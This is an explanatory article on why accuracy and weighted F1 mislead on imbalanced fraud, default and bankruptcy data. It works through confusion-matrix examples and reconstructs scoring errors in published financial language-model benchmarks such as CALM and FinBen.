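# Why accuracy and weighted F1 mislead on imbalanced financial data, and what to report instead

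## Rare events in financial data and how a classifier is scored

Banks, lenders and insurers often need to predict whether a card payment is fraudulent, a borrower will default, a company will go bankrupt or a policyholder will make a claim. In each task, a program receives one record, such as the amount and time of a payment or the ratios from a company's annual accounts, and sorts it into one of two groups. This task is called binary classification, and the program is called a classifier. The classifier learns from past records with known outcomes, and researchers then test it on records not used in training.

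Most payments are honest and most companies survive the year, so fraud and company failure are rare events in financial data. The rare event to detect is called the positive class, and all other records form the negative, or majority, class. Prevalence is the share of records in the positive class. In public financial data, it ranges from about 0.1% for some kinds of fraud to 20% for some collections of loans. At the low end, accuracy, the share of correct answers, is close to worthless as a measure of detection.

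### The public datasets

Much of the published testing draws on a small pool of public data. *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few* (Feng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) combines nine datasets into a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) for language models that assess credit and risk. Two of them, German and Australian credit applications, are small and fairly balanced between good and bad cases. The table below lists the other seven. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2025) uses two fraud datasets from that benchmark and adds two more, IEEE-CIS and PaySim. *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (Tanna, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) uses loans from Home Credit and Lending Club. The rarest corporate events are in *V4FinBench* (2026), a benchmark of more than a million yearly company records from Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

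| Dataset | One record is | Records | Prevalence | A positive label means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Card Fraud | a card payment | 284,807 | 0.17% | the payment was fraudulent |
| ccFraud | a simulated transaction | 1 million or 10 million | 5.98% | fraud |
| IEEE-CIS | a transaction | 590,540 | 3.5% | fraud |
| PaySim | a simulated mobile-money transaction | 6.4 million | 0.13% | fraud |
| Home Credit | a loan application | about 307,000 | about 8% | the borrower defaulted |
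| Lending Club | a peer-to-peer loan | 533,000 to 1.3 million | 12 to 22% | the borrower defaulted |
| Polish | a company's financial statement | 43,405 | about 5% | the company went bankrupt within the forecasting period |
| Taiwan | a company's financial data | 6,819 | about 3% | bankruptcy under stock-exchange rules |
| V4FinBench | one company in one year | 599,000 to 1 million per task | 0.19 to 0.36% | severe financial distress, now or up to five years ahead |
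| Porto Seguro | a car-insurance customer | 595,212 | 3.6% | the customer filed a claim |
| Travel Insurance | a travel policy | 63,326 | about 1.5% | a claim on the policy |

Several of these figures need a comment, because the sources disagree with each other and occasionally with themselves.

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) published the Credit Card Fraud data, which cover two days of payments by European cardholders in September 2013 and include 492 frauds, or one payment in 579. Feng and colleagues list 1,048,575 records for ccFraud, while the class counts that Tan and colleagues give add up to exactly 10 million. The smaller number is the most rows that fit below the header of an Excel sheet, so someone probably opened the large file in a spreadsheet and saved only the rows that fit. The share of fraud is nearly the same in both versions. PaySim has a worse problem, because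 its account-balance columns can reveal which transactions are fraudulent, and Tan and colleagues advise readers to put more weight on results from the other three fraud datasets.

The prevalence of defaults in a loan dataset depends partly on which loans researchers keep, because a loan that is still running has no outcome yet. Feng and colleagues sort Lending Club loans into "Fully Paid" and "Charged Off" (defaulted). Tanna and colleagues, who used about 533,000 resolved loans, put the default rate at 12 to 22%, depending on the filtering. Two papers that report results on Lending Club may therefore have tested on rather different data.

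Feng and colleagues appear to have swapped the bankruptcy shares of the two older bankruptcy datasets. Their text gives 3% for the Polish companies and 4.8% for the Taiwanese, but their results imply about 5% and 3%. Some of the models they tested answered "no" for every company, so the accuracy of those models equals the share of companies that did not go bankrupt. That accuracy was 94.9% on the Polish test records and 96.8% on the Taiwanese ones. The table uses the shares implied by the results.

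The Polish and Taiwanese datasets define "bankrupt" differently. The Polish data come in five parts, one for each forecasting period. In the first part, the label gives a company's status five years after the financial statement, and 271 of the 7,027 statements (3.9%) belong to companies that went bankrupt, according to the dataset's official page, *Polish Companies Bankruptcy*. *Taiwanese Bankruptcy Prediction* (2020) defines bankruptcy according to the business regulations of the Taiwan Stock Exchange.

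*V4FinBench* does without bankruptcy filings altogether. Its compilers look at the last annual report available for a company and call the company distressed if three things hold at once:

- its debts exceed its assets (negative equity);
- it has negative EBITDA, meaning a loss even before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation;
- its short-term assets cover less than 60% of its short-term liabilities.

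A company that went through bankruptcy proceedings with positive equity in its last report would therefore be labelled negative. To build the forecasting tasks, the compilers remove a distressed company's final one to five years of data, then label its last remaining record positive and all earlier ones negative. This is one reason prevalence is so much lower than in the Polish data. The average company contributes about five yearly records, and at most one can be positive in any task. The current-year task has 3,587 positives among 1,000,087 records, and the five-year task has 1,154 among 598,832.

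### Does an insurance label mean a claim or a fraud?

The two insurance datasets need the most care because papers describe their labels differently. One comes from Porto Seguro, a Brazilian insurer that released its data for a public forecasting contest. Packt's *Understanding the competition and the data* reproduces the contest's own explanation that the label "signifies whether or not a claim was filed for that policy holder". The *porto-seguro* entry on OpenML, a public repository of datasets, likewise says the goal was to predict whether a driver would file a claim in the following year. Feng and colleagues present both insurance datasets as collections of genuine and fraudulent claims, in which "fraudulent claims are far fewer than legitimate ones". That description is wrong for Porto Seguro, whose label does not record fraud.

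The evidence for Travel Insurance is less direct but supports the same conclusion. In the published version of the records, *cra travelinsurace* (the misspelling is in the title), the task is to give the "claim status" as yes or no. Each record has nine fields: the agency and its type, the sales channel, the product, the length of the trip, the destination, the net sales, the commission and the traveller's age. These fields describe the policy or the traveller, not a loss, an accident or the amount of a claim, so a fraud investigator would have nothing to examine. The label almost certainly means that the customer made a claim.

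A good score has different uses in claim prediction and fraud detection. A model that predicts claims helps an insurer set prices, and the customers it flags have done nothing wrong, whereas a fraud model picks out people to investigate. A Porto Seguro result measures how well a model predicts claims, so it shouldn't be read as evidence about fraud detection.

### From a record to a decision

Most classifiers give each record a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, which is higher for records that look more like the positive class. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the system flags every record with a score above it. Lowering the threshold makes the same model flag more records.

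Researchers choose thresholds in different ways. Tanna and colleagues kept the default, which is 0.5 for a probability. *V4FinBench* instead picks the threshold that works best on a separate set of validation records and applies it unchanged to the test records. Tan and colleagues asked language models for a risk score from 1 to 5 and treated a 4 or 5 as a flag.

For a language model to classify a record, a program writes the record out as text and adds a question, which the model answers with yes or no. For example, one Travel Insurance record becomes a line listing the agency EPX, a cancellation plan, a 45-day trip to the United States and a traveller aged 24, and the correct answer is "no".

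Once every test record has a flag or no flag, there are four possible outcomes, and the confusion matrix is the table that counts them. For fraud they are:

- **true positives (TP)**: frauds that the model flags;
- **false positives (FP)**: honest payments that it flags, in other words false alarms;
- **false negatives (FN)**: frauds that it misses;
- **true negatives (TN)**: honest payments that it leaves alone.

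Three basic measures come straight from these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision is the share of flagged records that are truly positive, such as the fraction of alerts in an analyst's queue that turn out to be real. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of positive records that the model flags, so it measures how much of the fraud the system finds. The false positive rate is the share of negative records that the model wrongly flags. Precision and the false positive rate both depend on the number of false alarms, but the false positive rate divides that number by the number of legitimate payments, which is very large in these datasets.

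When the threshold falls, the model keeps all its old flags and adds new ones. Recall and the false positive rate can only rise or stay level, because their denominators, the numbers of actual frauds and honest payments, do not change. Precision can move in either direction because its denominator is the number of flags. It usually falls in practice, because the newly flagged records look less like fraud than those already flagged.

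This assumes that the rare event is the positive class, but some papers reverse the convention. Feng and colleagues treat the majority class as positive in their main benchmark, while Tan and colleagues treat fraud as positive. If legitimate payments are the positive class, a recall of 0.99 means that the model recognises 99% of them, but it does not measure how much fraud the model catches. Readers need to know which class is positive to interpret any precision or recall figure in a paper.

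### One fraud model at three thresholds

A made-up example with round numbers shows how these measures behave. A payment company tests a fraud model on 100,000 transactions, of which 200 are fraudulent. The prevalence is 0.2%, close to that of the Credit Card Fraud data. The company tries the same model, with the same scores, at three thresholds:

- Setting A has a threshold so high that the model flags nothing.
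- Setting B has a lower threshold. The model flags 300 transactions, and 120 of them are frauds.
- Setting C has a lower threshold still. The model flags 2,000 transactions, and 160 of them are frauds.

These figures determine all the others. In Setting B, for instance, 120 of the 300 flagged transactions are frauds, so the other 180 are false alarms. The model misses 80 of the 200 frauds and correctly leaves 99,620 of the 99,800 honest transactions unflagged. The three confusion matrices are as follows.

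**Setting A**

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Honest | 0 | 99,800 | 99,800 |

**Setting B**

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Honest | 180 | 99,620 | 99,800 |

**Setting C**

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 1,840 | 97,960 | 99,800 |

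Setting A has a recall of 0/200, or zero. Its precision is 0/0, which is undefined because the model flags no records, though software often prints it as zero. With the threshold this high, the model is a constant classifier, one that gives the same answer for every record.

In Setting B, precision is 120/300 = 0.40 and recall is 120/200 = 0.60. Three in five alerts are false, but the 300 alerts include 120 frauds, whereas 300 transactions picked at random would include 0.6 on average.

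In Setting C, recall rises to 160/200 = 0.80 and precision drops to 160/2,000 = 0.08. Precision is even lower among the flags that Setting C adds. It keeps the 300 flags of Setting B and adds 1,700 more, which contain only 40 further frauds, so an analyst who works through the added flags will find about one fraud in every 43. Whether that is a good use of the analyst's time depends on what a missed fraud costs compared with a false alarm.

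## Why accuracy and weighted F1 stay high when nothing is detected

Setting A catches none of the 200 frauds, but it classifies 99,800 of the 100,000 transactions correctly, so its accuracy is 0.9980. Setting B catches 120 frauds but has a lower accuracy, 0.9974. This happens because nearly all transactions in fraud data are legitimate, so accuracy depends mostly on how many legitimate payments are classified correctly.

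Accuracy is still the usual way to score a classifier. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, with a share above 50% at each.

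### Accuracy as an average of two recalls

Honest payments have a recall too. It is TN / (TN + FP), the share of them that the model leaves alone. If π is the prevalence of fraud, then

accuracy = π × (recall on frauds) + (1 − π) × (recall on honest payments)

Accuracy is the sum of the true positives and true negatives divided by the number of records. The true positives are the number of frauds times the recall on frauds, and the true negatives are the number of honest payments times the recall on honest payments. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the identity in this form and includes an example in which a rule that never predicts the positive class has an accuracy of 0.990 at a prevalence of 1%.

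The rare class therefore counts only in proportion to its prevalence. In the running example, catching every fraud instead of none raises accuracy by only 0.002. Setting B gains 0.0012 from the frauds it catches but loses 0.0018 through false alarms. Setting C gains 0.0016 and loses 0.0184.

A model is more accurate than one that flags nothing only if its precision is above 0.5. Each caught fraud turns a wrong answer into a right one, and each false alarm does the reverse, so accuracy changes by (TP − FP) divided by the number of records. This change is positive only if more than half of the flags are correct. Setting B has a precision of 0.40, so its accuracy is lower than Setting A's.

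Good models are sometimes more accurate than a model that flags nothing, but only by a tiny margin. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) tested five models on card payments with 0.173% fraud, and every model had an accuracy of at least 99.9%. A model that flagged nothing would have had 99.83%.

### Weighted F1 and the constant classifier

Many researchers know that accuracy is unreliable on imbalanced data and report weighted F1 as well or instead. *TeleAntiFraud-28k* (2025), a benchmark for detecting telephone fraud, uses weighted F1 to score judgements of whether a call is fraudulent, and *Accept or Deny?* (2025) uses it to score language models that decide on loan applications.

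F1 for one class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In counts, the F1 for frauds is

F1 (frauds) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For honest payments, the true negatives take the place of the true positives. A missed fraud is now a false positive, because the model wrongly called it honest, and a false alarm is a false negative. The sum of the errors stays the same:

F1 (honest payments) = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

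Weighted F1 then averages the two, using each class's share of the records as its weight:

weighted F1 = π × F1 (frauds) + (1 − π) × F1 (honest payments)

The weights are the same as in the formula for accuracy, so the rare class again counts only for its prevalence.

The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, may have helped to hide this. It says that the "weighted" option of the *f1_score* function alters the plain average "to account for label imbalance". The option does so by giving the common class more weight, but a reader can easily take the phrase to mean that it corrects for imbalance. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024), a paper on language models and human judgement, makes this mistake when it recommends weighted F1 for imbalanced data on the ground that the weighting stops the majority class from having too much influence.

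For a two-class problem, scikit-learn's *f1_score* returns the F1 of a single class by default, so researchers have to request the weighted version. But *classification_report* automatically prints a weighted average below the scores for each class. In an early release, according to the *sklearn.metrics.f1_score* documentation, "weighted" was the default for problems with more than two classes.

A classifier that gives every record the same label shows how high weighted F1 can be when nothing is detected. Suppose that label is correct for a share p of all N records.

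- For the class it always predicts, there are pN true positives, (1 − p)N false positives and no false negatives. The F1 is 2p / (2p + 1 − p) = 2p / (1 + p).
- For the class it never predicts, there are no true positives, so the F1 is 0.

The first class has weight p and the second has weight 1 − p, so

weighted F1 = p × 2p / (1 + p) + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p² / (1 + p)

The same classifier has an accuracy of p. The table gives both scores for a classifier that always predicts "no", at four class balances found in the public datasets.

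| Share of negatives (p) | Prevalence | Comparable data | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 8% | Home Credit loans | 0.9200 | 0.8817 |
| 0.95 | 5% | Polish bankruptcies | 0.9500 | 0.9256 |
| 0.97 | 3% | Taiwanese bankruptcies | 0.9700 | 0.9552 |
| 0.998 | 0.2% | Credit Card Fraud | 0.9980 | 0.9970 |

For a classifier that detects nothing, weighted F1 is always a little lower than accuracy. When positives are rare, the gap is about half the prevalence π. Since accuracy is 1 − π, weighted F1 is roughly 1 − 1.5π. Accuracy exceeds 0.95 when prevalence is below 5%, and weighted F1 does when prevalence is below about 3.3%. Most of the fraud and bankruptcy datasets described earlier have a prevalence below or close to 3.3%.

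The formula also applies to a model that flags every payment. This model is right only about the frauds, so in the running example p and accuracy are both 0.002, and weighted F1 is about 0.000008. The model that flags nothing scores almost 1 on both metrics and the model that flags everything scores almost 0, although neither separates any fraud from any honest payment.

### The three thresholds scored

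| | Frauds caught | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 (frauds) | F1 (honest payments) | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0 | 0 | 0.9980 | 0 | 0.9990 | 0.9970 |
| Setting B | 120 | 180 | 0.9974 | 0.4800 | 0.9987 | 0.9977 |
| Setting C | 160 | 1,840 | 0.9812 | 0.1455 | 0.9905 | 0.9888 |

Flagging nothing gives the highest accuracy of the three settings. Its weighted F1 is the second highest, 0.0007 below Setting B and well above Setting C, which catches four in five frauds.

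Weighted F1 does at least rank Setting B above Setting A. The F1 for frauds rises from 0 to 0.48, but with a weight of 0.002 that adds only 0.00096 to the weighted score. False alarms lower the F1 for honest payments, which has a weight of 0.998, and so subtract 0.0003. In Setting C, the fraud class adds just 0.0003, while the honest class contributes 0.0085 less than in Setting A. Accuracy and weighted F1 can therefore respond more to a modest rise in the false positive rate than to a large improvement in detection, which may barely change them.

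Settings A and B differ slightly in accuracy and weighted F1, but both scores round to 1.00 in both settings. A results table with two decimal places would therefore show a perfect model in both rows.

Weighted F1 can be higher than both accuracy and macro F1, the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores. In Setting B, weighted F1 is 0.9977, accuracy is 0.9974 and macro F1 is 0.74. Weighted F1 is also the highest of the three in Setting C. Some papers, including *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), which used language models to sort survey answers, describe weighted F1 as a compromise between the other two measures, but that description doesn't fit data like these well.

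### How catching a fraud can lower weighted F1

Weighted F1 has another defect. Unlike accuracy, it is not monotonic, as Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. Monotonicity, one of five properties that Opitz says people may expect of a metric, means that adding a correctly classified record to the test set never lowers the score and adding a misclassified one never raises it.

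Take a test of 1,040 transactions with 10 frauds. The model catches all 10 and raises 30 false alarms. The F1 is 20/50 = 0.40 for frauds and 2,000/2,030 = 0.9852 for honest payments, so

weighted F1 = (10 × 0.40 + 1,030 × 0.9852) / 1,040 = 0.9796

Now one more fraud arrives, and the model catches that too. The F1 for frauds improves to 22/52 = 0.4231, the F1 for honest payments stays where it was, and

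weighted F1 = (11 × 0.4231 + 1,030 × 0.9852) / 1,041 = 0.9793

The model has made no new mistake, and its score is lower. Accuracy moves in the right direction, from 0.97115 to 0.97118.

Weighted F1 falls because the new fraud gives more weight to the class with the poor F1, and this outweighs the small improvement in that F1. It raises the fraud class's term in the numerator from 4.00 to 4.65, a gain of 0.65. Because the denominator also grows by one record, the gain would have to be about 0.98 to keep the average level.

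One more caught fraud would also lower weighted F1 in Settings B and C. In Setting B, it would add 0.90 to the numerator, but 0.998 is needed to keep the average level. In Setting C, it would add only 0.30.

Opitz's proof concerns the opposite failure, in which an error raises the score. For example, a model that flags all of 40 transactions, 10 of them fraudulent, has a weighted F1 of 0.100. If a 41st transaction is fraudulent and the model misses it, the score rises to 0.105. Opitz's formula implies that this can happen only while weighted F1 is below 0.5. A fraud model that flags few transactions scores far above that, so losing credit for a correct catch is the more relevant problem here.

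The objection applies to comparisons between different test sets, such as those for two successive months, but not to comparisons of two models on the same records. A month with more fraud can have a lower weighted F1 even if the model catches every additional case. But if two models are tested on the same records and differ only in that one catches a fraud the other misses, the better model has a higher F1 for both classes and therefore a higher weighted F1.

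### Micro F1, weighted recall and F1 for the majority class

Two other scores with more elaborate names are accuracy again. Micro F1 adds up the counts for both classes before computing a single F1. Every wrong answer is then a false positive for the class that the model chose and a false negative for the class that it should have chosen. With k right answers and e wrong ones,

micro F1 = 2k / (2k + e + e) = k / (k + e) = accuracy

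The first formula in this section is weighted recall, the average of the two classes' recalls weighted by class share. It equals accuracy, according to the documentation for scikit-learn's *recall_score*. A results table that lists accuracy, micro F1 and weighted recall therefore reports the same measurement three times, and their agreement is not evidence that the model is good.

The F1 for a single class involves no weighting, but it misleads in a similar way if the majority class is the positive one. A classifier that always predicts the majority class has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p) for that class, which is higher than its accuracy, p. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, describes an example from language processing. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, and some systems labelled it a noun every time. For nouns, this guess has a recall of 100% and a precision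 of 90%, so its F1 is about 0.95, though it never recognises the verb.

*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) gives a hypothetical medical example with 91 sick patients and 9 healthy people. The classifier labels 90 of the sick patients and all 9 healthy people as sick. With the sick as the positive class, its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95.

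In the running example, the F1 for honest payments is highest, at 0.9990, in Setting A, which detects no fraud. A company that chose its threshold by this score would therefore choose Setting A.

This matters for reading published work because Feng and colleagues treat the majority class as positive in their main benchmark. It can also happen by accident, since scikit-learn by default computes F1 for the class labeled 1. If a lender's file uses 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default, the software will return the F1 for repaid loans, and readers won't be able to tell from the number alone.

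### Recovering accuracy from precision and recall

Papers often report precision and recall but leave out accuracy, or give all three without the confusion matrix. If the prevalence is known, precision P and recall R for the rare class are enough to work accuracy out. The derivation adds up the two kinds of error as shares of all records:

1. The model misses a share 1 − R of the positives, so missed positives make up π(1 − R) of all records.
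2. True positives make up πR of all records. For every true positive there are (1 − P)/P false alarms, so false alarms make up πR(1 − P)/P.
3. Accuracy is whatever remains:

accuracy = 1 − π(1 − R) − πR(1 − P)/P

For Setting B, the missed frauds are 0.002 × 0.40 = 0.0008 of all records and the false alarms are 0.002 × 0.60 × 0.60/0.40 = 0.0018, which gives an accuracy of 0.9974 as before. For Setting C, the same terms are 0.0004 and 0.0184, which gives 0.9812. The identity does not work for a model with no true positives, because precision is then zero or undefined, so the false alarms have to come from the counts.

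The identity can be used to make results from different papers comparable and to catch mistakes. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) develops the second use into a general method, which checks whether any confusion matrix with the stated class counts could have produced all the reported scores, allowing for rounding. Rounding matters a good deal when precision is low. If Setting C's precision is reported as 0.08, the true value may be anywhere from 0.075 to 0.085, and with a recall of exactly 0.80 the accuracy may range from about 0.980 to 0.982. A paper that reported those precision and recall scores at the same prevalence with an accuracy of 0.995 would contain an error.

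Working backwards from accuracy to precision is much less informative. Suppose a paper reports a prevalence of 0.2%, a recall of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.99, rounded to two places. Precision could be between about 0.08 and 0.22, so an analyst might open anywhere from fewer than 5 to about 13 alerts for each fraud found.

### When accuracy is the right measure

As Opitz notes, accuracy estimates the probability that a prediction is correct. If a company takes its test records from the same population as its future transactions, that probability is how often the model will be right in use. The company needs no other metric if every error costs the same amount.

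Flores and colleagues make this precise. They assign a cost c to a false alarm and 1 − c to a missed positive, and define regret as the average cost per record compared with perfect decisions. When the two costs are equal, c is 1/2 and

accuracy = 1 − 2 × regret

If a missed fraud did no more harm than a needless alert, the model with the highest accuracy would also have the lowest regret. The regret would be 0.0010 in Setting A, 0.0013 in Setting B and 0.0094 in Setting C. Setting A would deserve its first place, because it makes 200 errors and Setting B makes 260. The company would then be better off without alerts.

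Few payment companies would accept that premise. Setting B becomes cheaper than Setting A once a missed fraud costs more than one and a half times as much as a false alarm. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011), a study of how class balance affects decision trees, names fraud detection and medical diagnosis as fields where errors on the rare class usually cost more. It also notes that accuracy assumes a known and unchanging class distribution. Flores and colleagues add that the people affected must agree on the trade-off between the two errors, and they judge that these conditions rarely all hold in practice.

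Even when the true costs are unknown, a rough estimate of what a missed fraud costs is likely to be a better guide than the assumption that it costs the same as a false alarm. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) argues for scoring a classifier by the total value of its decisions, and examines what happens when the assumed values are wrong. Even with errors of almost 20% of the largest value, this method picked the worse classifier less often, on average, than many popular metrics did.

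Accuracy has a limited justification that weighted F1 lacks. Weighted F1 is neither the probability that a prediction is correct nor a measure of total loss when false positives and false negatives each carry a fixed loss. Powers objects that, because F1 depends on both how common a class is and how often the model predicts it, an average weighted by class size has no clear meaning, and a model can raise it by predicting the common class more often. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

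## What the two scores hid in published financial tests

The benchmark of Feng and colleagues shows these effects well because its results table lists accuracy and F1 next to the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predicted and true labels. MCC runs from −1 to 1, and software reports 0 for a model that gives every record the same answer. The 2023 models are long out of date, but later benchmarks reused both the datasets and the scores.

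### Constant answers in the CALM results

On the Polish bankruptcy data, Meta's open model Llama 2 scored 0.949 on accuracy and 0 on MCC. On Porto Seguro, ChatGPT scored 0.970 on accuracy and 0 on MCC. Both models answered "no" every time, so Llama 2 found no bankrupt company and ChatGPT found no customer who would make a claim.

The F1 next to these figures depends on which version of the paper one reads. The latest version gives 0.924 for Llama 2 and 0.955 for ChatGPT. These are the weighted F1 scores of a constant classifier:

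2 × 0.949² / 1.949 = 0.924

2 × 0.970² / 1.970 = 0.955

Yet the paper's text describes the majority class as the positive one, which would make the F1 scores 0.974 and 0.985. An earlier version of the table prints those two numbers. Despite this match, the result for Bloomz, an open model that answered "yes" to everything, casts doubt on whether the majority class was the positive one.

| Test | Model | Its constant answer | Accuracy | F1 in the earlier version | Majority-class F1 | Weighted F1 |
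|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | Llama 2 | no | 0.949 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.924 |
| Polish | Bloomz | yes | 0.051 | 0.098 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Porto Seguro | ChatGPT | no | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.955 |
| Porto Seguro | Bloomz | yes | 0.030 | 0.059 | 0 | 0.002 |

(The last two columns are calculated from the class shares.)

Bloomz predicts bankruptcy for every company, so its F1 for the healthy majority class is 0. The printed 0.098 is its F1 for the bankrupt class. The earlier table gives each of these models the F1 for whichever class it always predicts. A weighted average of the two classes' F1 scores would give the same result if the weights came from the model's predictions instead of the true labels.

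One can test that idea on a model that gave both answers. CALM is the language model that Feng and colleagues trained on credit and fraud data. On Credit Card Fraud, it has an accuracy of 0.947, an MCC of 0.151 and an F1 of 0.922. The test set has 2,278 records, according to a later benchmark that reuses it. Bloomz flagged all of them and has an F1 of 0.003, which is possible only if three are frauds. Given those totals, only one confusion matrix fits CALM's accuracy and MCC: it caught all three frauds and raised 121 false alarms. Its F1 is then

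- 0.973 for the majority class;
- 0.971 as a weighted average with the true class shares;
- 0.922 as a weighted average with the shares of CALM's own predictions.

Only the last matches the table. The same calculation also reproduces CALM's printed F1 on ccFraud (0.402) and Travel Insurance (0.908). The most likely cause is a coding error. Scikit-learn's *f1_score* expects the true labels first and the predictions second. Swapping them leaves each class's F1 unchanged but weights it by how often the class was predicted instead of how often it occurs.

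The reconstruction also shows how badly accuracy and weighted F1 rank these models. Llama 2 scored 0.999 on both but caught none of the three frauds, while CALM caught all three and scored well below Llama 2 on both. CALM's result is still not impressive, since only 3 of its 124 flags were right. Three frauds are also too few to measure recall reliably, because a single miss would have cut CALM's recall from 100% to 67%.

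Feng and colleagues noticed part of the problem. They point out that most of the open models have accuracy and F1 scores near the class ratio and an MCC near zero, and conclude that these models mostly give one answer. They were kinder to ChatGPT, which the earlier version describes, together with GPT-4, as "approaching the power of the expert systems", meaning conventional models built for one task. But ChatGPT's MCC lies between −0.008 and 0.066 on all six of the imbalanced fraud, bankruptcy and insurance datasets. On Credit Card Fraud, its scores fit one or two flags, all of them wrong, and it has an accuracy of 0.998. (Some of the expert-system figures come from artificially balanced test sets, so they are a poor yardstick anyway.)

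### Cells that cannot both be right

The formulas for a constant classifier also reveal errors in the latest version of the table. On German, Lending Club and ccFraud, the Llama results pair the accuracy from always predicting one class with the F1 from always predicting the other. In the German test data, always predicting the more common class gives an accuracy of 0.660 and a weighted F1 of 0.525, while always predicting the other class gives 0.340 and 0.173. The same set of predictions cannot produce an accuracy of 0.660 and a weighted F1 of 0.173.

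In the earlier version, the two scores agree. Llama 2 has accuracies of 0.660, 0.808 and 0.941 on the three datasets and F1 scores of 0.795, 0.894 and 0.969. On each dataset, both scores match those of a model that gives the same answer every time. The mismatch therefore probably arose when the F1 column changed. The paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal or at a conference, so there is no final published table to check against.

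GPT-4 may also have been tested on small samples rather than the full test sets. Its accuracies on the six imbalanced datasets are 0.810, 0.580, 0.650, 0.730, 0.790 and 0.835, all multiples of 0.005. Samples of 200 records would always give multiples of 0.005, whereas test sets of one to four thousand records would give six of them by chance about once in 15,000 times. The first five figures would also fit samples of 100. Feng and colleagues do not give a separate sample size for GPT-4.

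GPT-4's MCC on Credit Card Fraud is stronger evidence that it was tested on different records. It answered 81% of the records correctly and gave no usable answer for 11%, so it got at least 8% wrong. On the full test set, that is about 180 errors. Even if GPT-4 had caught all three frauds, that many false alarms would limit its MCC to about 0.12, but the reported MCC is 0.331. The records it was given must therefore have included a larger share of fraud, so its scores are not comparable with those in the neighbouring columns. At the usual prevalence, a sample of 100 companies would include only three to five bankruptcies.

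### The same models with fraud as the positive class

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues ran most of the same models on 2,000 simulated customs declarations, of which 22.2% were fraudulent, and this time they made fraud the positive class. ChatGPT, Vicuna and both Llama models had an accuracy of 0.778 but a precision and F1 of 0, the scores a model gets by labeling every declaration non-fraudulent. Feng and colleagues note that reversing the positive class makes these one-sided predictions clear.

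Positive-class F1 can also mislead, because a model that flags nearly everything can get the highest score when positives are as common as they are here. Bloomz flagged every declaration, so its precision equals the fraud rate of 0.222 and its F1 is 2 × 0.222 / 1.222 = 0.363. CALM has the highest F1 in the table, 0.368, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that its training carried over to a new task. But its precision was 0.230, so the declarations it flagged were barely more likely to be fraudulent than ones picked at random. GPT-4 has a lower F1 of 0.264, but its precision of 0.255 is a little better than chance.

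### What later benchmarks report

Xie, Han and colleagues (2024), in *FinBen*, took over all nine datasets for a much broader benchmark of financial tasks. For the credit, fraud, bankruptcy and insurance tests they dropped accuracy and reported F1 and MCC. They do not say which F1. The benchmark's software can compute both a weighted and a macro version, but the constant answers show which one reached the table:

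| Test | Model with an MCC of 0 | F1 in FinBen | Weighted F1 of a constant "no" | Majority-class F1 of a constant "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | LLaMA2 7B-chat | 0.92 | 0.924 | 0.974 |
| Taiwan | Gemini | 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.984 |
| Travel Insurance | FinGPT | 0.98 | 0.978 | 0.992 |

Weighted F1 misleads most on the Credit Card Fraud test. FinGPT, a model adapted for finance, and InternLM, a general model, both have a weighted F1 of 1.00 but an MCC of 0.00, because they labeled every payment legitimate, including the three frauds. On ccFraud, Gemini has the highest weighted F1, 0.90, with an MCC of 0.00, while Mixtral has the highest MCC, 0.16, with a weighted F1 of 0.48.

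Reporting MCC was an improvement. Xie and colleagues use it to explain that weaker models put all cases into a single class. But they give no precision or recall for the rare class, so a reader can't tell from an MCC of 0.16 how many frauds Mixtral caught or how many customers it wrongly flagged.

Parts of the table are also unusable. ChatGPT has an F1 of 0.20 and an MCC of −0.10 on eight of the nine datasets, and GPT-4 has 0.55 and −0.02 on the same eight. Datasets as different as German loans and card fraud would not produce identical pairs, so someone probably copied one row down the column. LLaMA2 70B has an F1 of 0.17 on six datasets. That is the correct weighted F1 for a constant answer on German, the first of the six, but a constant answer on Credit Card Fraud can only give 1.00 or 0.00. Averaging the column would therefore count one German result eight times, and the preprint gives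 no usable evidence of how well GPT-4 detected fraud.

The public ranking that followed kept the same two scores, F1 and MCC. Hugging Face's *Introducing the Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (2024) lists both for all nine datasets and recommends F1 as "especially important in cases of class imbalance". It defines F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which gives a score for one class but doesn't specify how to combine the scores of two. The leaderboard inherited its tasks from FinBen, so its F1 is probably weighted too. If so, the recommendation is backwards, because weighted F1 is misleading when classes are imbalanced. The announcement also describes the Polish and Taiwanese data as records of loan applicants, although they are company accounts.

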